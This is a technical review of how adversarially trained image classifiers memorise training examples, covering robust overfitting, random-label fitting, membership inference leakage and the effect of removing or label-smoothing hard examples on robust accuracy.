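In practice, an experimenter can only measure whether the network is right under a stated attack. An example's clean and robust scores can differ a lot. After adversarial training, the car photograph might still have a clean score of 0.01, but the network might resist the attack with probability 0.97 if the photograph was in the training set and 0.45 if it wasn't, giving a robust score of 0.52. Training on the photograph would then make the network much more likely to resist attacks on it, while barely changing how often the network recognises the car without an attack.

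The score can miss memorised examples that have duplicates. If a dataset contains the same odd photograph twice, removing one copy leaves the other, so both copies score close to zero.

Measuring the score for every example takes a lot of retraining, but its average is easy to estimate. The first probability, averaged over the training set, is the training accuracy. The second averages to the accuracy on examples the network did not train on, which is the test accuracy for a training set one example smaller. The average score is therefore almost exactly the training accuracy minus the test accuracy.

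We can therefore estimate average memorisation from the accuracies that *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) reports for CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. The two columns of scores below were calculated by subtraction.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, training and test | Average clean score | Robust accuracy, training and test | Average robust score |
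|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100%, 95.01% | 0.05 | 0%, 0% | 0.00 |
| PGD | 99.99%, 87.25% | 0.13 | 96.08%, 46.61% | 0.49 |
| TRADES | 99.50%, 87.99% | 0.12 | 76.06%, 46.50% | 0.30 |

Adversarially trained networks do memorise, and their robustness on training images depends heavily on having trained on those images. But a high average score doesn't show that memorising helps, because if two methods both fit the training set perfectly, the one with the lower test accuracy automatically gets the higher average score. PGD training has a much higher robust score than TRADES, yet their robust test accuracies are nearly identical. Any extra memorisation in PGD training therefore doesn't seem to have made the network more robust on new images.

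### Why memorising rare examples could help

Feldman argued that memorising training examples can improve accuracy on new inputs, because real datasets have a long tail of rare cases. Textbooks had long treated memorising as simply a failure to learn. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a class such as "bird", which has a main group of similar images and many uncommon species. A network can learn the main group from what its members share. If an uncommon species appears in just one training image, the network can fit that image only by memorising its label, which may help it classify a test image of the same species.

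Suppose, for illustration, that there are 5,000 rare kinds of image, each making up 1 in 50,000 of all images, or 10% in total. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 37% of these kinds would appear exactly once. Those kinds would account for about 3.7% of test images. A network that memorised the single training examples could classify many of these test images correctly, whereas one that did not fit labels supported by only one example would have little information about how to classify them.

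The network can't distinguish a rare example from a mislabelled one, so it has to memorise both. Memorising a wrong label does little damage if it changes the network's predictions only for inputs very close to that example.

An influence score can test for the benefit directly. It works like Feldman's score, but it measures how much removing training example $i$ lowers the probability of a correct answer on *test* example $j$. Xu and colleagues report that pairs with high influence usually look alike, as the argument predicts. They also report that about 40% of the training images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, have a memorisation score above 0.15, so the tail is a substantial part of the dataset.

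Adversarial training fits these images too. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, a ResNet18 trained with PGD correctly classified almost all of the 40% when they were unaltered and about 80% of them under attack. A larger network got nearly all of them right in both conditions. However, the scores come from standard training, and adversarial training might have to memorise a somewhat different set of images.

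The long-tail argument makes the memorisation explanation worth testing but does not establish it. Standard training already fits every training image, including rare ones, so it should already get the benefit. To explain a gain over standard training, adversarial training would have to memorise examples that standard training doesn't, or memorise the same ones in a more useful way. For example, fitting a whole neighbourhood of each rare image, instead of a single point, might extend its label to more of the similar test images, but it might equally do this with a wrong label.

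### Adversarial training on random labels

Dong and colleagues tested how much an adversarially trained network could memorise. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes, then trained a WRN-28-10 (a residual network with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width) against a ten-step attack with a step size of 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. On true labels, both PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% clean and robust training accuracy. On random labels, TRADES still reached 99.80% clean and 99.55% robust training accuracy, but PGD training made no progress.

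They found the same difference on CIFAR-100, on a set of house-number photographs, with two other architectures and with an $\ell_2$ budget, although TRADES did not reach 100% on the house numbers. TRADES also fit random labels at a budget of 16/255. At 32/255, neither method could fit random labels, or even fit the true labels completely.

#### Why PGD training fails

Write $J(\theta)$ for the loss on the worst permitted version of an example and $L(\theta)$ for the loss on the unaltered example. Dong and colleagues assume that moving the input a distance $r$ changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by at most $Kr$, for some constant $K$. Then for any two settings of the weights,

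$$\big\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\big\|_2\le\big\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\big\|_2+2\varepsilon K$$

The proof uses the fact that the worst-case input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so replacing one with the other changes the gradient by at most $\varepsilon K$. Doing this at both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ gives $2\varepsilon K$.

When the two settings are very close, the first term on the right nearly vanishes but $2\varepsilon K$ stays the same size. A tiny step in the weights may therefore change the adversarial gradient abruptly, because a different altered image can become the worst one. Gradient descent works badly if the gradient changes this abruptly at each step.

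This is an upper bound, so it allows jumps but doesn't prove that they happen. Dong and colleagues derive a similar bound for TRADES, but its constant can't be compared with $K$, and the theorem alone doesn't explain why TRADES works and PGD training doesn't. Their measurements are stronger evidence. Near the initial weights, a small move changed the PGD gradient sharply, while the TRADES gradient changed smoothly. The gradients for the same data also changed direction more from one pass to the next under PGD training than under TRADES.

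TRADES seems to avoid the problem because it has a separate loss on unaltered images, which dominates at first. For about the first 25 passes through the data, clean training accuracy rose but robust training accuracy didn't. The network apparently memorised the random labels on the original images before extending them to altered ones, whereas PGD training has no such initial stage.

Bigger networks, weaker attacks and other optimisers did not rescue PGD training. It did succeed with a budget of 1/255, but failed from 2/255 upwards, which is at least the direction that a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ would suggest. What worked at the full budget was to phase in the adversarial loss:

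$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big[(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\gamma\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\Big]$$

with $\gamma$ rising gradually from 0 to 1. By the end this is exactly the PGD objective, and the network fitted the random labels. So the network had room for them all along, and ordinary PGD training just couldn't find its way there.

#### What the random-label result is worth

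The figure of nearly 100% comes from training without the usual safeguards against overfitting. Dong and colleagues write that these safeguards do not significantly affect the ability to memorise, but their results fit that claim poorly. When they trained on random labels with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random crops and flips of the images, clean training accuracy stayed at 99.25%, but robust training accuracy fell to 69.62%. On true labels, the same safeguards lowered robust training accuracy only from 99.65% to 97.28%. Adversarial training normally uses both safeguards, so it probably memorises less readily than the figure of nearly 100% suggests.

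The random-label network also failed to resist attacks on new images. Its clean test accuracy was 9.79%, about what guessing would give, and its robust test accuracy was 0.15%, so attacks could overturn about 98% of its correct answers. It had learned to give stable answers around its training images but not around other images. Random labels are an extreme case, because similar images get conflicting labels and the decision boundary has to pass between them. Still, nothing here suggests that memorising alone produces general robustness.

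A trained network's complexity is also a poor guide to how well its robustness will carry over to new images. Dong and colleagues compared four proposed measures for predicting the gap between robust training and test accuracy. Two measure the size of the weights, one measures how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, and one measures how flat the loss is as the weights change. On the first three, some networks trained on random labels looked simpler than networks trained on true ones, even though their gap was far larger. Flatness with respect to the weights was more reliable.

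When only some of the labels were wrong, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Networks therefore seem to learn general patterns first and memorise later, in both adversarial and standard training. This order fits Dong and colleagues' account of robust overfitting.

The experiment shows that networks can memorise adversarial examples, and that whether they do so depends on the training algorithm. It can't show where the gain on true labels comes from, because random labels offer nothing to learn that would apply to a test image, so there is no gain to explain. A network that can fit random labels may still learn something general. Wei and colleagues describe work in which networks trained on randomly labelled images, with data augmentation, still developed features useful for the true classes.

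### Membership leakage

If a network responds differently to its training examples than to new ones, an observer may be able to tell them apart. Song and colleagues used a simple test called membership inference. They took equal numbers of training and test images, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time, and guessed "training" whenever the network's confidence in the correct label was above a threshold. In a second version, they first altered each image with PGD.

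On CIFAR-10, the better version of the test was right 57.43% of the time for the standard network and 75.67% for the PGD-trained one. On a set of face photographs the figures were 55.85% and 68.83%, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, 57.12% and 64.49%. The test's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 networks also rose with the perturbation budget used in training, from 66.54% at 2/255 to 72.43% at 4/255 and 75.67% at 8/255.

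These figures sound like fresh evidence of memorisation, but they mostly repeat the gap in accuracy. Suppose an observer guesses "training" whenever the PGD-trained network classifies the altered image correctly. This is right for 96.08% of training images and wrong for 46.61% of test images, so its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(0.9608-0.4661)\approx 74.7\%$$

The confidence threshold adds only about one percentage point.

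#### Tests on individual examples

A single confidence threshold for all images is a poor way to identify which examples a network has memorised, because an easy image gets high confidence whether or not it was in the training set. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that setting the threshold separately for each example greatly improves the test. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) does this by comparing networks trained with an example to networks trained without it. In *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit that includes LiRA, each CIFAR-10 network trains on about half of the 50,000 images, so every image is in the training set of some networks and not others. LiRA's comparison is nearly the same as the one behind Feldman's score, but it uses confidence instead of correctness.

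*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that good regularisation removes most of LiRA's advantage without reducing the network's accuracy. If so, much of the leakage that LiRA detects in other networks did not improve their accuracy, which weakens the case for treating leakage as a sign of useful memorisation. The same paper found that the short list of most exposed examples changed from run to run, although the overall ranking stayed informative. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that these attacks rarely identify a training example beyond doubt. A list from a single run is therefore a poor basis for deciding which examples to remove in an experiment.

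Song and colleagues also came close to measuring Feldman's score for adversarial training. They left ten images out of the CIFAR-10 training set, one from each class, retrained the network, and recorded how much its confidence on those images changed. They did this six times, for 60 images in all. The changes were larger with adversarial training than with standard training. This is better evidence than a threshold test because it compares the same image in and out of the training set. But 60 images is a small sample, and with only one retraining per image, we can't separate the effect of removal from ordinary variation between runs. Nobody checked whether removing these images made the network worse on other images.

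#### Robustness with little leakage

Some results in the same paper count against the memorisation explanation, at least for robust accuracy. Song and colleagues also trained networks on Fashion-MNIST with interval bound propagation, which minimises a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on particular adversarial examples.

| Training method on Fashion-MNIST (budget 0.1) | Clean test accuracy | Robust accuracy, training and test | Best membership inference accuracy |
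|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.18% | 4.35%, 4.14% | 57.12% |
| PGD | 90.88% | 96.91%, 68.06% | 64.49% |
| Interval bound propagation | 86.26% | 82.60%, 78.44% | 52.67% |

The third network was the most robust on test images and leaked the least. Its average robust memorisation score was only about 0.04, yet its robust accuracy was 74 points above that of the standard network. The method guarantees correct answers for 74.17% of test images, so this robustness can't be explained by the PGD attack missing the network's weaknesses. Song and colleagues attribute the low leakage to the network's poor fit to its training data, and it did lose about six points of clean accuracy. The method uses no adversarial examples, so it isn't strictly adversarial training, but it shows that a network can become far more robust while memorising very little.

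#### Small training sets

Adversarial training doesn't always increase leakage either. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) defines leakage as the difference between average test and training loss, and analyses a linear classifier on data in which every feature has mean $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. With enough training examples, adversarial training increases leakage if the budget is below $\mu$. At a budget of $2\mu$, it reduces leakage for any training set size.

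The reason is easiest to see one feature at a time. Multiply each example's feature value by its label and take the average, which should come out near $\mu$. Standard training chooses the sign of the feature's weight by whether this average is above or below zero, so a single example matters only if it can push the average across zero. Under adversarial training the dividing line moves to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is a little below $\mu$, the average is often close to the line and individual examples matter more. At $2\mu$ the line is on the far side of the average, and the classifier ignores most features altogether. (Hayes's formula reverses the weight of a feature that falls short of the line, when the exact solution is to set it to zero. Correcting this changes the size of the effects but not their direction.)

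A budget of $2\mu$ lets an attacker turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, so this half of the result has little practical interest. Hayes's experiments are more useful. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary budget of 8/255. Adversarially trained networks leaked more than standard ones when the training set was large, as Song and colleagues had found, but less when it had only 200 to 500 images.

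Flek and colleagues reported their gains on scarce data, where the memorisation explanation ought to work well because each example counts for more. If adversarial training makes a network depend less on individual examples in that setting, memorisation is an unlikely source of the gain. The evidence is thin, though, because Hayes used a single threshold, and in one comparison at 500 images the larger loss gap came with the lower membership accuracy. A few hundred photographs are also very different from the thousands of collisions and sensor readings in the tabular experiments.

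## Whether memorised examples help or harm

Adversarially trained networks memorise many training examples, which could increase their robustness, reduce it or have no effect on it. Researchers have tested this by stopping training early, removing particular examples and softening labels. Most results suggest that memorisation lowers robust accuracy, although memorising rare examples seems to raise clean accuracy.

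### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust test accuracy through long runs of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight update) after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first cut, the network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. This fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the adversarial loss on the training images was still going down. They called the effect robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

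| Dataset | Robust test accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack, best and final | Robust test accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61.0%, 54.4% | 74.8%, 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8%, 48.6% | 71.6%, 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1%, 21.4% | 43.2%, 37.5% |
| ImageNet (smaller budgets) | 37.3%, 14.5% | 37.0%, 5.2% |

The best figures are slightly too high, because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop training. TRADES overfitted too, falling from 55.9% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD training, stopped at the right time, matched the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES, so early stopping accounted for much of its apparent advantage. Weight penalties and standard data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules produced smoother curves, but these still fell and had lower peaks.

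A standard network has almost no robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, so the gain from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was about 57 points at its peak and 49 at the end. Whatever the network learned after the peak therefore didn't produce the gain, and reduced it by about eight points. The curve alone doesn't show that memorising caused the drop. It also doesn't show what the network learned before the peak, when 100 passes through the data were enough for it to memorise some examples.

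### Labels that demand too much confidence

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels, which give one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. With these labels, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the labelled class. That is reasonable for a clear photograph of a cat, but less so for a blurry one. Suppose a blurry photograph is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, and a permitted change makes the two equally likely. Training on the one-hot label still pushes the network towards certainty that the altered image is a cat. They argue that the network can reach that certainty only by memorising the image, and that this makes it less robust on test images.

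They give two findings in support. Robust overfitting did not occur at small budgets, where altered images stay close to the originals and the labels should still be appropriate. Two networks with different initial weights also largely agreed on which training images were hard. Kendall's rank coefficient between their rankings was 0.85, which means they put about 92.5% of image pairs in the same order. So difficulty seems to depend on the images rather than the training run. But this doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because a correctly labelled image can be hard for every network if it is unusual.

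Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average $\hat p_i$ of the network's past outputs on each training image $x_i$. It adds a penalty when the output on the altered image $x_i'$ departs from that average:

$$L\big(f(x_i'),y_i\big)+w\,\|f(x_i')-\hat p_i\|_2^2$$

If the network had low confidence in its prediction for an image early in training, the penalty discourages high confidence later. The table compares this penalty with two alternatives on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing makes every image's label slightly less confident. Co-teaching trains two networks together, and each selects examples whose labels seem reliable for the other to train on. The table reports robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a widely used combination of strong attacks.

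| Training method | Clean accuracy, best and final checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best and final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.75%, 84.82% | 47.74%, 41.84% |
| PGD with label smoothing | 82.68%, 85.16% | 49.02%, 44.39% |
| PGD with co-teaching | 81.94%, 82.22% | 49.60%, 48.49% |
| PGD with temporal ensembling | 82.35%, 82.79% | 50.59%, 49.62% |

Dong and colleagues say that discarding suspect examples does worse than temporal ensembling because it leaves less training data. But co-teaching, which discards them, raised final robust accuracy by 6.7 points, compared with 7.8 for temporal ensembling, so most of the benefit was available without the suspect examples. Between the best and final checkpoints of plain PGD training, clean accuracy rose by about one point and robust accuracy fell by six. If networks memorise late in training, memorising may help clean accuracy and harm robust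 accuracy.

### Atypical images

Xu and colleagues separated the effects on common and rare kinds of CIFAR-100 image. They called a training image atypical if its memorisation score on Feldman's measure was above 0.15, and typical if it was below 0.02. They called a test image atypical if standard networks' success on it depended heavily on an atypical training image.

As PGD training went on, clean accuracy on the atypical test images rose to about 40%. Robust accuracy on them stayed at about 10%, even for a large network that eventually resisted attacks on nearly every atypical *training* image. The network had memorised how to resist attacks on those images, but this did not carry over to similar test images. Xu and colleagues suggest that each rare kind of image has too few examples for a network to learn robustness on it.

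They then trained networks on all the typical images and none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. Without any atypical images, a ResNet18 had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. With all of them, its accuracy fell to 85% and 44%. This is a large effect, and it occurred even though a bigger training set usually helps and the atypical images make up about 40% of CIFAR-100.

When the memorised examples were removed, the gain in robust accuracy from adversarial training on typical images apparently grew from about 44 points to about 52. This assumes that standard training gives almost no robust accuracy with or without those examples. The memorisation explanation predicts that the gain should shrink. However, the memorisation scores came from standard training.

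Xu and colleagues think that the harmful atypical images are those that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that memorises such a plate may confuse apples with plates. To support this, they report that the average "cosine distance" between the network's internal representations of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they added the atypical images. But the formula they give is for cosine similarity, which is higher when representations are more alike. If they computed what the formula describes, the classes became easier to tell apart, which counts against their explanation, although the accuracy results don't depend on this measurement.

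### Removing hard examples

Lee and colleagues instead ranked CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by how often the network misclassified the unaltered image during training. They then removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images. The robust accuracies below are for adaptive auto attack, a strong attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
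|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing hard images raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The benefit grew until about 20% of the images were removed and then declined. It also depended on the perturbation budget and the attack. When Lee and colleagues removed only the hardest 10%, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 rose from 51.80% to 52.56% under the strong attack but fell from 56.44% to 56.18% under PGD. At 2/255, it fell under both attacks.

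Several other experiments show that the hard images are unusual in what they teach. A network adversarially trained on all the images fitted up to 100% of the hardest 5,000 under attack, while one that trained without them got 0% of them right. Easy images showed no such dependence. (The comparison leaves out all 5,000 at once, whereas Feldman's score leaves out one at a time, so it may exaggerate how much each image depends on its own presence.)

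Hard images still contain patterns that predict the class in new photographs. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest gave 77.60% clean test accuracy, close to the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. But these patterns apparently don't remain predictive under attack. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% for the easiest. When Lee and colleagues gave the hardest 5,000 images random labels, clean accuracy fell but robust accuracy hardly changed, so correct labels on these images seem to contribute nothing to robustness.

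Lee and colleagues explain this theoretically with a linear classifier and two kinds of input. Normal inputs have a robust feature of strength $\eta$, which exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$. Hard inputs lack it and instead have a "memorisation feature" that is strong in training inputs and weak in test inputs. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training examples, adversarial training gives the robust and memorisation features weights in the ratio $m:n$. They conclude that more hard examples lower accuracy on normal inputs. But the memorisation feature is zero in normal inputs, so in their printed formula a larger $n$ only rescales the classifier's output, which cannot change any answer unless the classifier also has a constant offset.

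There is a more convincing route to the same conclusion. An attacker can alter the memorisation feature even where it starts at zero, and the formula omits this. Once it is included, the average margin by which the classifier gets a normal input right under attack is proportional to

$$\eta-\varepsilon-\frac{n}{m}\,\varepsilon$$

With $\eta=2$, $\varepsilon=1$ and noise of standard deviation 1, robust accuracy is about 84% without hard examples and 77% with one hard example for every four normal ones. In this version, memorising harms robustness because it gives the attacker another feature to exploit.

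### Softer labels for hard examples

Since hard examples help clean accuracy, Lee and colleagues looked for a way to keep them. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, rescales the difficulty of each image to a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1. It then sets the target probability of the correct class to

$$\lambda_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

and divides the rest equally among the other classes. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the easiest image keeps a target of 1, one with $s_i=0.4$ gets 0.8, and the hardest gets 0.5.

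On CIFAR-10, this smoothing raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. The same total amount of smoothing, spread evenly over all images, gave a robust accuracy of only 51.99%. Robust accuracy rose by about two points on CIFAR-100 and on STL-10, another photograph collection. On images of house numbers, it rose by 6.8 points under the strong attack but by 23.7 under PGD. The smoothing may have made the loss gradient less useful to PGD without making the network equally robust to other attacks.

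The comparison with even smoothing suggests that overconfidence on hard images causes the harm. This fits Dong and colleagues' account better than the view that hard images are useless.

Removing 10,000 hard images only partly tests the memorisation explanation, because the network still memorises many of the others. The PGD-trained network of Song and colleagues had an average robust memorisation score of 0.49 across the CIFAR-10 training set. Even if 10,000 images had the maximum score of 1, the remaining 40,000 would still average about 0.37. In the experiments that compared pruning with label smoothing, the network had also trained on the hard images for 90 passes before Lee and colleagues removed them. The results suggest that fitting the hardest images doesn't produce the gain in robustness, but moderate dependence on the other images could still contribute to it.

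### Removing confident examples

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed almost the opposite set of images. They noticed that networks suddenly become confident about many training images when overfitting begins, which they call over-memorisation. In standard training on CIFAR-10, removing every image with a very low loss after the first learning-rate cut lowered the final test error from 4.84% to 4.63%. Removing only the images that had recently become confident lowered it to 4.42%, but removing only those that had been confident all along raised it to 5.57%. The network's loss on the recently confident images barely rose after it stopped training on them, so it seems to have retained what it learned.

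For adversarial training, they made the program skip each training image whose loss, when unaltered, was below a threshold.

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Final accuracy under 20-step PGD | Final accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.16% | 42.70% |
| PGD, skipping confident images | 52.52% | 32.90% |
| PGD with random augmentation | 47.84% | 44.27% |
| The same, with repeated augmentation of confident images | 50.39% | 46.62% |

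Skipping high-confidence images lowered robust accuracy by almost ten points under the stronger attack, although it appeared to eliminate robust overfitting under PGD. Lin and colleagues suggest that removing the images discarded some useful information.

Their threshold makes this likely. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct class, so the program skipped images that the network wasn't confident about in any ordinary sense. On CIFAR-100 they used a threshold of 4.0, which corresponds to 1.8%, compared with 1% for guessing. The skipped images must therefore have included many that the network had learned normally. Lee and colleagues also lost robust accuracy under a strong attack when they removed easy images, so the two papers agree more than their descriptions of memorisation suggest. Augmenting the low-loss images instead of skipping them gave smaller gains,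 but these persisted under both attacks.

### Memorising wrong labels

The harm is easiest to prove when the memorised label is wrong. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) considers inputs that fall into small regions of radius $\rho$, each containing only one class. A small share of the training labels, chosen at random, is wrong, and the classifier fits every label. With enough data, almost every region contains at least one mislabelled example. Any two points in a region are at most $2\rho$ apart, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to $2\rho$ can move any input in such a region onto the mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

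More precisely, suppose there are $k$ regions that together cover a share $c_1$ of the inputs, each with probability at least $c_2/k$, and each label flips with probability $q$. A perfect fit to

$$\frac{k}{q\,c_2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

training examples then gives a robust error of at least $c_1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100 equally likely regions and 1% of labels flipped, about 76,000 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable, with 95% probability. Clean accuracy may remain almost perfect, because the classifier can be wrong only at the mislabelled points themselves.

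Sanyal and colleagues saw this pattern in standard networks trained on noisy copies of two handwritten digits. When some labels were flipped, test error could stay near zero while adversarial error rose sharply. In the network's internal representation, most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. The network took longer to fit the wrong labels than the right ones, which would explain why stopping early helps. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images had shown similar damage. But wrong labels can't be the main reason why standard networks are easy to fool, and Sanyal and colleagues agree that removing them would not be enough.

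They also claim that adversarial training avoids memorising some wrong labels. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained two networks. The standard one fitted every label, while the adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. But the adversarially trained network still memorised most of the label noise. About 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images had random labels, and it fitted about 8,000 of these, of which only about 900 would be correct by chance.

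### Examples that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung's *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) offers a theory of why a network memorises some examples and not others. They trained 60 networks for each architecture, using six robust training methods with ten random starts each, and stopped each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 ResNet-18 networks got the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong. The number was 8,979 for a smaller architecture and 1,559 for the largest. They call these images robustly unlearnable, and think larger networks have fewer of them because they can represent more robust features. But these are training images, so larger networks may also have memorised more of them before reaching peak robust accuracy.

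In their mathematical model, each input consists of patches, one of which carries the signal while the rest are random noise. Most inputs carry a signal $u$ that the network can represent. A few carry another signal $v$, and the mathematics forces the network's weights to ignore it. Training then goes through three stages:

1. The network learns $u$, and its loss on ordinary examples becomes small.
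2. The few examples with $v$ still have a high loss, so they account for most of the remaining weight updates.
3. Because the network can't use $v$, it fits those examples through the random noise in their other patches. An attacker can then add similar noise to ordinary test inputs and outweigh $u$.

Robust test error on ordinary inputs goes to zero when there are no unlearnable examples, but stays at about one half or more when there are even a few. The proof explains how a memorised example can increase error on images quite unlike it, which the argument about wrong labels does not explain. But the proof requires the number of features to be at least about the square of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10 that would be 2.5 billion features, while each image has only 3,072.

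The experiments are more persuasive than this mismatch suggests. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, and PGD-trained networks overfitted more as the share of unlearnable images grew. They also trained "student" networks to reproduce the output probabilities of a robust "teacher" on altered images. They used entropy to measure each teacher's uncertainty on images that were hard to learn robustly. Entropy runs from 0 for certainty to 2.30 for an even spread of probability over ten classes.

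Averaged over five versions of the method, the students of a teacher with an entropy of 0.059 lost 7.23 points of robust accuracy after their peak and ended at 40.68% under AutoAttack. The students of a teacher with an entropy of 1.882 lost only 0.53 points and ended at 50.59%. Their clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 85.10% compared with 84.33%. So a network can avoid most robust overfitting without losing clean accuracy, although the two teachers differed in more than their uncertainty about these images.

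### More data and less repetition

Robust accuracy also responds to the amount of training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Their inputs have $d$ independent features. The two classes have means $+\theta$ and $-\theta$, where the entries of $\theta$ are about 1 in size, and the noise on each feature has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about $d^{1/4}$. One training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For robust accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the necessary number $n$ satisfies, up to constants,

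$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\lesssim\; n\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

The lower limit holds for any learning method. One can see where $\sqrt d$ comes from in a classifier whose weights $w$ are the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. Each feature of a test input adds about 1 to the score in the right direction, for a total of about $d$. An attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. When $n$ is small, each weight is mostly noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the attack lowers the score by about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. This is less than $d$ only if $n>\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

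This classifier doesn't depend on either memorisation or correlations. Each example matters less as $n$ grows, and the features are independent within each class. Repeating the same examples wouldn't change the average, but new examples help because their noise cancels out.

The amount of data needed for robustness depends on the distribution. If every feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier can undo any attack that changes each feature by less than 1 by rounding to the nearer value, so one example can again be enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. In their experiments on images of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off at smaller training sets than robust accuracy did.

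Additional images without human labels also help. Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tried, only training with such images could beat early stopping, and only at some points in training, because robust accuracy varied wildly from one pass to the next. Lee and colleagues tested robust self-training, which uses an existing classifier to label these images. It reached 57.26% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.08% for TRADES alone. Difficulty-proportional smoothing added 0.6 points to robust self-training, about half of what it added to TRADES. A smaller gain would be expected if the extra data had already reduced the harm from memorising, but smoothing added equally little to a method that regularises the weights and uses no extra data.

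Image generators can supply far more images. According to its identifier, the overconfident teacher in Lee and Chung's comparison was trained with 100 million images from a diffusion model. A typical run of 200 passes through CIFAR-10 shows a network 10 million images, counting repeats, so a run of the same length could draw on those 100 million generated images without repeating any.

If robust accuracy rises as each image appears less often, that does count somewhat against memorisation, since a network has fewer chances to fit any one image. It isn't decisive, because fewer repeats usually come with more distinct images, which could help in several ways:

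- They give a better estimate of each class, as in the Gaussian example.
- They make it easier to learn higher-order correlations, which can take many examples.
- They include more rare kinds of image. A network that memorised each of them once could then get *more* test images right by memorising.

Generated images add a further complication because the generator learned from real photographs and may have memorised some. Early stopping comes closer to isolating the effect of repetition, since the set of images stays the same. Rice and colleagues got better results after about 100 passes than after 200, but the learning rate also changed over that period.

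### The case for memorising rare examples

The evidence that memorising helps is stronger for clean accuracy. When Lee and colleagues removed hard images, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points, but it did not fall when they removed the same number of easy ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy on atypical test images rose as the network fitted more atypical training images. Feldman's argument predicts these benefits.

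Sanyal and colleagues connect this with the usual *loss* of clean accuracy in adversarial training. They found pairs of nearly identical CIFAR-10 images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that a standard network classified correctly and an adversarially trained network misclassified. They searched for these pairs by hand, so the pairs illustrate the idea but don't show how common it is. In a more systematic comparison, training images that only the adversarially trained network misclassified had higher memorisation scores than average. They conclude that adversarial training ignores rare examples, which improves robustness but lowers accuracy on similar test images.

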